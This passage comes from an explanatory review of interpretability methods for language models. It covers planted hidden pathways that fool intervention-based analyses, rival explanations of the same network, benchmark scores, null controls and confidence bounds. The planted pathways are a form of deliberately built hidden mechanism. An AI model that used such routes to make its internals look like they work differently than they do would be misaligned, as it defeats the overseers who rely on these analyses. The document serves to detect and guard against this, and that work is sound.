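| Projecting onto nearby natural states, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states, measured where the intervention was made, was a poor guide to whether an intervention succeeded through the model's own mechanism. On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural state scored below 0.5 for every model and every type of pathway, so successes through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger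 one.

The same distance did better, at 0.53 to 0.84, when used to pick out interventions dominated by a planted pathway from among all interventions, including failed ones. But researchers usually cite successful interventions as evidence.

Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, gave inconsistent results. This matters in practice because *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses it to decide which patches to flag. Grant and colleagues' test takes the part of an edited state outside the natural region, adds it to other natural states and checks whether the output changes. The test did better than distance to the nearest natural state on the visible pathways, but did not reliably do better on the in-range ones.

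Clamping worked well for the visible pathways, though for the silent ones this result is close to circular. Those units are always at zero in ordinary runs, so clamping switches them off, and Liu and Chen defined the right label in almost the same way. They treat the in-range pathways as the real test, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on these in the three larger models because no single neuron had left its range. Moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones before clamping raised the scores to 0.73 to 0.85 on the two Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but no version of the detector worked reliably on Qwen's gender task.

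### What DAS does when a hidden pathway exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models that contained planted pathways. On the gender task, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes ran mainly through the visible kinds of pathway. For in-range pathways, the share was 6 to 25%.

The verb task gave more mixed results. With visible pathways, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where Liu and Chen consider the natural signal strong, but 47 to 76% in Qwen. DAS training rewards the right answer however the network produces it, so DAS tends to use whichever route is easiest to exploit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found that DAS could change the output of unmodified models at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect, though it attributes most such excesses to the training objective.

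The danger is clearer with a restricted version of DAS, which Liu and Chen barred from the 32 directions in which natural states vary most and from the direction that ordinary DAS had found. If the model's real signal lies in those directions, any success must come from elsewhere. On the gender task with visible pathways, restricted DAS still succeeded in 8 to 26% of cases, and planted pathways dominated at least 76% of these successes. The subspace illusion in GPT-2 had already shown that DAS can build such a route, but here researchers could test the route by switching it off.

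In GPT-2, they also tried penalising DAS when it pushed later layers away from their natural activity. On the gender task with visible pathways, the share of successes that ran mainly through planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help restricted DAS, whose remaining successes still relied almost entirely on the planted pathways. It seems to help when DAS can use the real mechanism, but not when the researchers have excluded that mechanism.

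### Hidden pathways in ordinary models

Liu and Chen then ran the clamping detector on unmodified models and counted a success as suspicious if it scored above 1. For every standard method, including DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen. When Liu and Chen barred it from only one or four of the main directions, about 30% of its successes on the verb task were suspicious: 49 of 154 in one test and 47 of 155 in the other. On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from the last token at layer 20, and in them the intervention pushed neurons that are active in ordinary runs outside their usual range. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction barred, none of restricted DAS's 2,232 successes across three tasks was suspicious.

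The Qwen cases are only candidates, because nobody planted a pathway there that could be switched off, and later layers may react to clamping in ways that make the score too high. They are also only a share of restricted DAS's successes, which occurred on only about 6% of Qwen's verb examples.

The low figures for standard methods suggest that hidden pathways visible in single units are uncommon. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 caught 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes of this kind, so the check would probably have found many of them if they were common. But it caught at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways, so the 0.8% figure is almost no evidence about unusual combinations of ordinary values. We might expect such combinations from a swap that mixes two natural states. The detector also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it can miss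 pathways that run through attention or other tokens.

The planted pathways show that DAS will use a hidden pathway if a convenient one exists, and that a high IIA doesn't reveal when this happens. They can't show how often training creates such pathways. Liu and Chen deliberately made the planted ones strong. Pushing a unit past its threshold by one standard deviation of natural variation changed the gap between the two answers by about 3, or by about 30 for the in-range pathways before the limits on each neuron took effect.

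In an ordinary model, a hidden pathway may also be less strange than a planted one. A neuron that is inactive on every sentence about kings and queens might have a normal function on other text. Switching it on would still give a misleading picture of how the model chooses between "he" and "she", but the neuron would be hidden only because of the prompts the researchers chose.

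## Whether several graphs can fit the same network equally well

Even when an intervention works through a network's ordinary pathways, more than one graph might predict its result. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria researchers have set. We already know that explanations are not identifiable when researchers allow any invertible map, so the interesting cases have stricter criteria.

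### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1.

One of their two strategies was to find a subnetwork and then interpret it. They listed all the subnetworks, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign each remaining neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. This gave 85 subnetworks with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

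The other strategy was to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions. Both of the XOR algorithms tested matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, in a total of 159 different ways.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted subnetwork.

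Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though going beyond four gates made no clear difference. This gives some hope for language models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks. But language models are also much larger, and when Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked.

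The totals depend heavily on the strategy. In one set of small networks trained without noise, the networks averaged about 107,000 interpreted subnetworks but only about 10 matches, spread over 2.7 algorithms. How serious this is depends on how many of these explanations really conflict.

### Graphs that differ without conflicting

For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list four formulas that match. Two of them are "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". The second formula's variables are on the same neurons as the first's, with true and false reversed. Any swap that changes "at least one" therefore also changes "neither", and the two formulas predict the same output. They describe one mechanism with different labels. The other two formulas are also relabelled versions of each other, so the four formulas describe two mechanisms.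 The researchers say they excluded trivial variations like these from their larger experiments.

Graphs can also describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. If we delete the variable "not both" and have the output step compute it from A and B, the new graph makes the same predictions about "at least one" but none about "not both".

A less obvious case involves two algorithms that seem to have nothing in common:

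| A | B | P: at least one | Q: not both | R: only A | S: only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One graph computes P and Q, then outputs "P and Q". The other computes R and S, then outputs "R or S". Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, so they would count these two graphs as incompatible.

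But suppose a network computes P and Q in its first layer and also keeps a copy of A. In its second layer, it computes R as "P and Q and A" and S as "P and Q and not A", then outputs "R or S". If we swap P or Q in the first layer, the output still equals "P and Q", because exactly one of R and S is 1 whenever P and Q both are. If we swap R or S in the second layer, it still equals "R or S". The graph with P and Q and the graph with R and S both match exactly, and both are right. Each leaves out a step that the other includes, and we could join them into one longer graph. Some of the 159 matches could be like this.

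### Two readings of the same neuron

Other explanations conflict. In one subnetwork for XOR, a first-layer neuron is most active when neither input is 1, less active when one of them is, and least active when both are. High activation means "neither" if the cut-off is 0.321, and "not both" if it is −0.003. A second neuron in the same layer can also be read either way. So in one interpretation the first neuron represents "not both" and the second represents "neither", and in another they are swapped. In both interpretations, the later layers compute whether "not both" implies "neither" and output the opposite, which is XOR.

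These interpretations imply different results when we intervene. We can test this by copying the first neuron's activation from a source run with A = 0, B = 0 into a base run with A = 1, B = 0. If the neuron carries "not both", its value is true in both runs and the output should stay at 1. If it carries "neither", its value changes from false to true and the output should become 0. The output can't be both 0 and 1, so this swap would refute at least one interpretation. Both passed the subnetwork strategy because it only compares gates with activations and doesn't swap activations between runs.

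Some other interpretations differ from each other only in situations that no input produces. For example, in one interpretation a second-layer neuron computes "not both, or neither", and in another it just passes on "not both". These always have the same value in ordinary runs, because if neither input is 1, then the inputs aren't both 1. To separate them, an intervention would have to make "neither" true and "not both" false.

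The enormous totals for interpreted subnetworks are therefore weak evidence of how many different graphs would pass interchange interventions. The matches found by starting from an algorithm are better evidence, but Méloux and colleagues score IIA for only one variable at a time, so a graph can pass even if it is wrong about what happens when two variables change together.

### Hypotheses that pass one test and fail another

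The set of graphs that survive also depends on which test researchers use. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2023), in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, compared three:

- Interchange interventions, as scored by IIA, compare only the outputs of the network and the graph.
- Causal scrubbing, developed by the research group Redwood Research, intervenes only on the network. It replaces activations with ones from other inputs for which the graph's variables have the same values. If the graph is right, this should leave the network's output unchanged. Parts of the network that the graph leaves out can take their values from any input.
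- Locally consistent abstraction checks one step at a time. It learns a translation from the network's activations to the graph's variables, and asks whether each variable has the value that the graph computes from the variables just before it.

A network with a duplicated mechanism shows how they can disagree. Suppose the network computes the XOR of A and B twice, in c1 and c2, and outputs their average. The graph has one intermediate variable, C, which is also its output, and we pair C with c1. On the base input A = 1, B = 0, c1 and c2 are both 1, so the network outputs 1.

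An interchange intervention replaces c1 with its value from a source input where XOR is 0. The copies now hold 0 and 1, so the network outputs 0.5. The graph fails because it predicts 0.

In causal scrubbing, we can replace c1 only with its value on an input that has the same C, so c1 stays at 1. But c2 isn't in the graph, so we replace it with its value on a random input. Half the time that value is 0, and the output falls to 0.5. Researchers usually measure how causal scrubbing changes a model's loss. Here the average squared error rises from 0 to 0.125, so the graph fails this test too.

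The local test checks each step in ordinary runs. In those runs, c1 always has the right value for C, and the output always equals C because the copies agree, so the graph passes.

Two other cases from Jenner and colleagues divide the tests differently:

| Hypothesis | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph includes one of two duplicate mechanisms | Fails | Fails | Often passes |
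| Every variable in the graph just stores everything it receives | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The graph contains invented steps that never affect the output | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A graph that stores everything passes causal scrubbing because no two different inputs give its variables the same values, which leaves nothing to replace. A graph with invented steps passes the first two tests because both measure only the output. For example, if a network always outputs 0, a graph that also always outputs 0 can have any intermediate steps and still pass.

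Researchers could insist on all three tests, but Jenner isn't sure they should. A stricter test may require a larger, less readable graph, and we know little about which kinds of strictness help an explanation hold on new inputs. A graph that includes one copy of a duplicated mechanism also may not be mistaken if we only want to explain ordinary runs. It describes c1 correctly, but using it to switch off the behaviour would leave half the behaviour in place.

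### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can look for several circuits that do the same job in a language model, though they cannot list every explanation of the model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could identify the indirect object alone, with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier searches. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as expected by chance.

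This is less damaging than it sounds. In a set of 20 such circuits, 11 connections appeared in every one, and those 11 alone were enough to choose the right name over 90% of the time. The circuits also only had to rank the right name above the wrong one. When the researchers used another search method and required circuits to reproduce GPT-2's full range of predictions, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 34%, compared with 6.4% under the looser requirement. Finally, although running a circuit with every other connection set to zero shows that it can do the task, this doesn't show that GPT-2 relies on it when everything is connected.

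Different circuits can also be samples of the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of supplying the next word when a sequence of words begins to repeat. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words, but they worked on each other's inputs, and swapping internal states between rare and common words also succeeded. The same methods did detect a difference in small networks trained to use two different rules. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, the circuits were not interchangeable, so researchers have to check this case by case.

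Different sets of individual neurons can also produce the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character often made a model prefer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Of the 28 cases in which the whole group changed the preferred answer, there were 17 in which two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so any subset with a large enough total effect might change the answer, and each subset need not be a separate mechanism.

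### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One could reply that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities but predict the same results. If several graphs let us predict and control a network equally well, we could likewise use whichever is most convenient.

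That seems right for graphs that agree about every intervention we care about. It doesn't help with the two readings of a single neuron, because they predict different outputs for the same swap. Anyone trying to control the network through that neuron would need to know which reading was correct. Choosing the simplest graph isn't reliable either, since a competing graph may have only one more variable.

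Another reply is to treat equivalent explanations as one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. On this definition, the relabelled XOR formulas are equivalent. The graph with P and Q and the graph with R and S both fit the two-layer network above, but they aren't equivalent. A network that computed P and Q and then the output directly from them would implement only the first graph, because when exactly one input is 1, P and Q have the same values whether it is A or B.

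Sun and Toneva use this idea to compare two models without interpreting either. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. The two models score near 1 if a model's own variants are no more similar to it than the other model is, and 0 if its variants are always more similar.

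One test of the method used six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. Pairs of networks that used the same algorithm scored high. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one duplicate-finding algorithm averaged 0.01. On indirect object identification, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 across the two. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

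The method can show that two models probably work in the same way without showing how they work. The method also depends on which maps researchers allow between networks and graphs, since unrestricted maps would make all the interpretations equivalent.

Researchers could also assume more about the network's structure. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) learns a graph from data instead of testing one a person proposed. It assumes that many low-level variables carry out similar functions, as genes often do. Under that assumption, a single graph is likely to explain the data best. For a language model, researchers would first need evidence that many of its neurons carry out similar functions.

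### Choosing interventions that separate rivals

If rival graphs predict different results, the obvious thing to do is to run the intervention on which they disagree. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, make this systematic. They start with a set of candidate graphs that fit the ordinary data and give every intervention a cost, which is higher the more it changes. They then repeat three steps:

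1. Find an affordable intervention for which at least two of the remaining candidates predict different results.
2. Carry it out on the network.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.

The search stops when no permitted intervention within the resource limit can distinguish the remaining candidate graphs. If the original set included the true graph, the search can't have discarded it, so every remaining graph must agree with it on all those interventions. Several graphs may remain, but it makes no difference which one we use within that limit.

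They tested this on networks that take images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determines whether to use the left or right of the other two, and the answer is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the ordinary images, large digits were nearly red and small ones nearly green, so a network could solve the task using either shape or colour. Standard image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no mistakes on new ones, but when the researchers edited a single digit, 26% of the answers were wrong according to the digits' shapes.

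For 18 networks built so that one unit represented each digit, the procedure needed about 14 edits per image to determine how a network would respond to changes up to a moderate limit. The guarantee held for every permitted intervention whenever the true description was among the candidates. When colours and outputs were continuous, a candidate agreed with the network if its predictions were within 0.05 of the network's.

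The guarantee can fail without warning if the true graph isn't among the candidates. In three of the networks, the unit for the first digit had no effect, because the network selected between left and right through a separate route. Every candidate graph wrongly included that unit as a cause, so the procedure, which picks interventions where the candidates disagree, did not test for the error. When the researchers allowed larger changes, including changes to the unit itself, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of those false guarantees.

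## Checks that separate a real mechanism from a spurious match

Khanzadeh and colleagues could recognise false guarantees partly because they had designed the networks and knew which unit was meant to represent each digit. Nobody knows an ordinary language model this well, but researchers can test a method on a network whose mechanism they know before they trust it on networks they don't understand.

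### Networks with a known mechanism

One way to get such a network is to compile it. Someone writes a short program using only operations that attention heads and feed-forward blocks can perform, and a compiler translates the program into transformer weights. The network needs no training, so its designers know what every part does.

Researchers can also train a network to contain a graph. Interchange intervention training, the reverse of DAS, fixes which activations belong to each variable and adjusts the network's weights until swaps produce the graph's outputs. Training for semi-synthetic networks, such as those in the 2024 collection InterpBench, also penalises any effect that components outside the graph have on the output. These networks get their weights from gradient descent, so the weights look more like an ordinary model's than compiled weights do.

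A method that reproduces a model's behaviour well may still pick the wrong connections, and testing it on a network with a known circuit can reveal this. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes a transformer trained to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification. The benchmark scores methods by AUROC, here the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. One method measures each connection's effect directly by replacing the value it carries. On GPT-2 Small, this method's circuits came closer to the full model's behaviour than those of any other method in the benchmark. On the known circuit, it scored only 0.28, while random rankings scored 0.44. The method is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain some of the low score.

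Success on networks with known mechanisms may not carry over to ordinary models. A compiled network typically gives each variable its own directions and has no spare copies or unrelated knowledge. Ordinary models pack many features into the same neurons and may perform the same computation in several places, which makes spurious matches easier. For instance, a map can make gender control the verb only if the model has a verb direction to use.

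Training a network on swaps ensures that it matches the graph under intervention, but people disagree about whether such a match shows what the mechanism is. Penalising the other components rules out some alternatives, though the chosen components could still reach the right answers in an unintended way. Liu and Chen plant pathways in a model that otherwise stays realistic, but this shows only whether an intervention used a planted pathway.

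### The causal-variable track of the benchmark

*MIB* also compares methods for finding causal variables in ordinary models. Researchers submit an alignment map, its inverse, and the location in the model and coordinates they pair with a variable. For most tasks, the organisers measure IIA on a private test set, using only inputs that the model answers correctly. They test every submission on the same swaps, so researchers can't choose swaps that suit their method.

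Some of the benchmark's swaps are designed to separate variables that are easy to confuse. Suppose the base question is multiple choice with options labeled A to D, and the last one is right. The source question labels its options W to Z, and the second one is right. If a subspace holds the position of the right answer, copying its value from the source to the base should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base question. If it holds the letter, the model should answer X.

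The benchmark hosted a public competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two entries for this track, both from one team. The table compares them with earlier results for Llama-3.1-8B, using the IIA at each method's best layer.

| Variable | Swapping all activations | DAS | Better 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the right answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
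| Position of the right answer | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| Whether to carry a one | 45% | 65% | 65% |
| Continent of a city | 62% | 83% | 89% |
| Country of a city | 53% | 64% | 79% |
| Language of a city | 57% | 70% | 79% |

Swapping all the activations at one place gets a perfect score for the letter, even though it uses no map and isolates nothing. DAS also gets a perfect score for the letter, so that score is no evidence that DAS isolated the variable. The DAS result for position is stronger evidence, because swapping all the activations does much worse on position.

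Both entries add a nonlinear step to DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network, while the other applies only a simple squashing function and does about as well. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method might learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. The small network is used only during training, so this worry may be less serious than it would be for a nonlinear map, but a higher IIA can't show whether the method found the variable or learned it.

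Neither entry improved on DAS for the carry variable. *MIB* had predicted that beating its baselines there would take genuine progress. Since the benchmark ranks entries by IIA, it would give high scores to maps like the one Sutter and colleagues later found for this variable, whether or not those maps were spurious. The ranking can show that one method controls a model better than another, but not that the model uses the variable.

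### What score a finding should have to beat

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing an interpretability method by running the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, to see whether it still finds one. In a similar test in 2009, researchers showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

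The usual choice is a copy of the network with random weights. After running the same search on several copies, researchers can calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of copies)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy matches the real network's score, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

The paper demonstrates this on probes, not interchange interventions. Probes on every layer of a trained BERT model predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) needs the same comparison, because Sutter and colleagues' most powerful map beat guessing by 30 points even on a random network. A margin of that size is therefore no evidence of a mechanism.

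Comparing a model with a fully random copy can miss other mistakes. The map that made gender control the verb combined two directions the model had learned. A random copy might have neither, and then the search would fail on it and the spurious match would look significant. Randomising only part of a network can reveal more. When Makelov and colleagues randomised just the feed-forward block in GPT-2 Small, DAS still found a direction with a large effect, because the surrounding parts of the model were still trained.

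Researchers can also leave the trained network unchanged and test how well a method can impose an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) did this with 29 grammar tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. It compared DAS with simpler ways of finding a direction, including linear probes, by measuring how much a swap shifted the odds between two possible next words. It then adjusted each method's score for how well that method could impose the arbitrary mapping.

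In the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, DAS had an average effect of 9.95 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.42 for the probe's direction. After the adjustment, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe 3.79. The probe also scored higher in every other model with at least 160 million parameters. Much of the advantage of DAS therefore came from its ability to make the model do things unrelated to the grammar.

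Another control is to replace a variable in the graph with an arbitrary version, as Sutter and colleagues did when they tested the carry variable with amounts other than 10. This can catch spurious matches that depend on what a model has learned, which tests on random networks may miss. If the arbitrary version also succeeds, the original graph might still be right, but its match is little evidence for it.

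A finding should therefore beat the highest of these scores:

- the score for doing nothing, since many swaps shouldn't change the answer
- the score for swapping all the activations at that place, if the claim is that a smaller part holds the variable
- the scores of the same search on randomised networks
- the scores of the same search on the trained network with arbitrary labels or effects

Every control needs the same kind of map, number of coordinates and amount of training as the test on the real network. If researchers report the best of 30 layers for the real network, they also have to report the best of 30 layers for each control.

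### Ablation and causes that hide each other

A successful swap shows that changing part of a network can change its answer. Ablation tests whether the network depends on that part, and can expose a match that relies on information the network doesn't use. Using ablation, Sutter and colleagues found that Llama's addition hardly depended on the plane that seemed to hold the carry variable.

Removing too much can make a spurious match look like a real mechanism. In the simplified example of gender and verbs, g held the subject's gender and n controlled the verb. Removing the whole plane would also remove n and disrupt the verbs, which might seem to confirm that gender controls them. If we remove only g and hold n at −3, the verb stays singular.

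An ablation that hurts the model's performance also doesn't show that the variable is labeled correctly in the graph. In the BERT example, the subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words held the words themselves. Removing it would probably have made the model's answers worse whichever description was right.

An ablation that doesn't hurt performance is also ambiguous, because other components may compensate. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when the main name-copying heads are missing. McGrath and colleagues (2023) named a similar response the Hydra effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* distinguishes backups from cases where two causes, each sufficient on its own, are active together.

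Suppose an input X is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 whenever A or B is 1. In one network, A and B both copy X, as in an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In another, A copies X, but B is a backup that becomes 1 only when X is 1 and A is 0.

| X | Intervention | Output if both copy X | Output if B is a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | set A to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | set B to 0 | 1 | 1 |
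| 1 | set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | set A to 0 and hold B at its ordinary value | 1 | 0 |

Suppose components A and B both copy an input X, and either one is enough to produce the output. Removing only one of them leaves the output unchanged, so testing them one at a time misses both. Searching for the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone each reproduce the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* recommends also activating components on inputs where they are inactive. Here, setting A or B to 1 when X is 0 shows that each can produce the output.

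That still isn't enough to identify the network, because the two networks give the same output in every row except the last. If B is a backup, its ordinary value is 0, so holding it there stops it from compensating and the output changes, which shows that the network normally relies on A. If A and B both copy X, B is already 1 and the output doesn't change.

An interchange match can also indicate the problem. If we pair a graph's only variable with A, the swap fails when the base has X = 1 and the source has X = 0. It succeeds for the other three combinations, so IIA is 75% in either network. Pairing the variable with A and B together raises IIA to 100%.

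In a real model, researchers don't know which components to combine. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three or more. The problem may be less severe than the example suggests. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* notes that effects in neural networks usually add up, so removing one cause has at least some effect. In 2024, it reported no known demonstration of several active causes completely hiding one another in a large language model, though researchers had already found backup components.

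### Sampling error and certification

All these tests use a sample of the possible interventions, so their scores have a margin of error. If 190 of 200 independent swaps succeed, IIA is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 98%.

A perfect score also has a margin of error. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If 300 random interventions all succeed, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Each multiple-choice test set in *MIB* has 50 questions, so a perfect score there gives a bound of about 6%.

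The calculation assumes that the swaps are independent. Eighteen inputs can form 306 pairs of a base and a different source, but these are much less informative than 306 pairs of fresh inputs. The bound also applies only to the distribution the researchers sampled. If one kind of swap always fails but makes up only 0.1% of that distribution, a sample of 300 would include no such swaps 74% of the time. Someone who mostly used that kind of swap would then see mostly failures.

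Researchers also have to choose the sample size before they see any results. If they keep checking the score and stop as soon as it looks good, they are more likely to stop when it is high by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds that remain valid however often researchers check the score.

The more efficient of these bounds works like a bet. To test whether the failure rate is at least 1%, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on success. With the largest bet allowed, each success multiplies the money by 1.005 and each failure cuts it by about half. If the failure rate is 1% or more, these odds don't favour the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. So researchers can stop whenever the money reaches 20 units and conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

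With no failures, this takes 601 swaps, about twice as many as a test with a size fixed in advance. The full method adjusts the bet as results arrive. Asiaee also gives a simpler bound that ignores how much the results vary, but with that bound, 300 swaps without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 16%.

Asiaee also lets researchers look for counterexamples by concentrating on swaps that seem likely to fail. They still draw some swaps from the original distribution and weight the results so that the average estimates the original failure rate. Targeting these likely failures can slow certification. In one comparison, a strategy that learned from past failures needed a median of 3,800 swaps to certify a score of 90%, while ordinary random sampling needed 1,217.

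The choice of interventions can matter much more than the margin of error. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a handwritten-digit classifier by keeping half of the 512 neurons in one layer. The simplified and original networks agreed 99% of the time when each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

When researchers search many places, the best score is partly luck. If they test 40 places and report the best one, they need about 666 swaps without a failure, instead of 299, to keep the same guarantee. They could also choose a place with one set of swaps and test it on another. Even with these precautions, as Asiaee says, certification makes the estimate reliable but doesn't establish that the graph captures the causal structure.

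### Testing a claim with 95% IIA

Suppose a language model reads loan applications that give the applicant's income, the minimum income for the loan and whether the applicant has unpaid debts. In the proposed graph, Y1 is True if the income meets the minimum, Y2 is True if there are no debts, and the answer is "yes" if both are True. DAS finds a subspace for Y1, and 380 of 400 held-out swaps produce the answer the graph predicts, for an IIA of 95%.

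The researchers first try the same procedure on a transformer trained to contain this graph. If DAS can't find Y1 there, they have reason to doubt their setup. If it can, they should be only slightly more confident in the claim, since they have learned about DAS, not the language model.

They then calculate the score of an intervention with no effect. If Y1 and Y2 are independent and each is True half the time, copying Y1 should change the answer in only a quarter of swaps, so this score would be 75%. If all 300 swaps that should leave the answer alone succeed, the other 100 must include all 20 failures. The intervention would then change the answer correctly in 80% of those 100 swaps, with a confidence interval from about 71% to 87%. This is still substantial control, but weaker evidence than the overall score of 95% suggested.

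Next, they repeat the search on 20 copies of the model with random weights. If the best copy scores 60% on the swaps that should change the answer, p is about 0.048, and random structure is a less likely explanation for the match. If three copies reach 80%, p is about 0.19, and the match is weak evidence of a real mechanism.

They also run the search on the trained model with an absurd graph, in which the decision depends on whether the applicant's name begins with a vowel. If DAS can make the name reverse the decision 75% of the time, the 80% for income should leave the researchers about as unsure as they were before the experiment. If it almost never can, they should be considerably more confident, because a map flexible enough to link unrelated directions would probably have linked these too.

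The subspace might still hold the income itself. To check, researchers take a base application with no debts, an income of 40,000 and a minimum of 30,000, which the model approves. The source has an income of 50,000 and a minimum of 60,000, so its Y1 is False. Copying Y1 should make the model refuse the loan, while copying the income should leave the loan approved. If such swaps usually produce refusals, the subspace probably holds the result of the comparison. If they usually produce approvals, the graph has the wrong variable there, however high the original IIA was.

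For the ablation, the researchers replace the subspace's value with its average. The model should still refuse everyone with debts, but it should no longer separate the others by income, so its accuracy should fall from nearly 100% to about 75%. A fall of that size, with all the errors among applicants without debts, would strongly support the graph. If accuracy doesn't fall, the researchers repeat the ablation while holding later components at their ordinary values. If accuracy then falls, that would suggest a backup had hidden the effect. If it still doesn't fall, the model may be using another copy of Y1 or may not need this one, and the researchers should be much less confident in the graph.

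Clamping later neurons to their ordinary ranges can then reveal some successes that came through hidden pathways. If most of the successes survive this check, the researchers can look at the 20 failures. If all 20 involve incomes written in words, the researchers can narrow the claim to incomes written in digits and draw 300 new swaps with such incomes, each of which should change the answer. If none fails, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such swaps is below about 1%, but they still won't know how the model handles incomes written in words.
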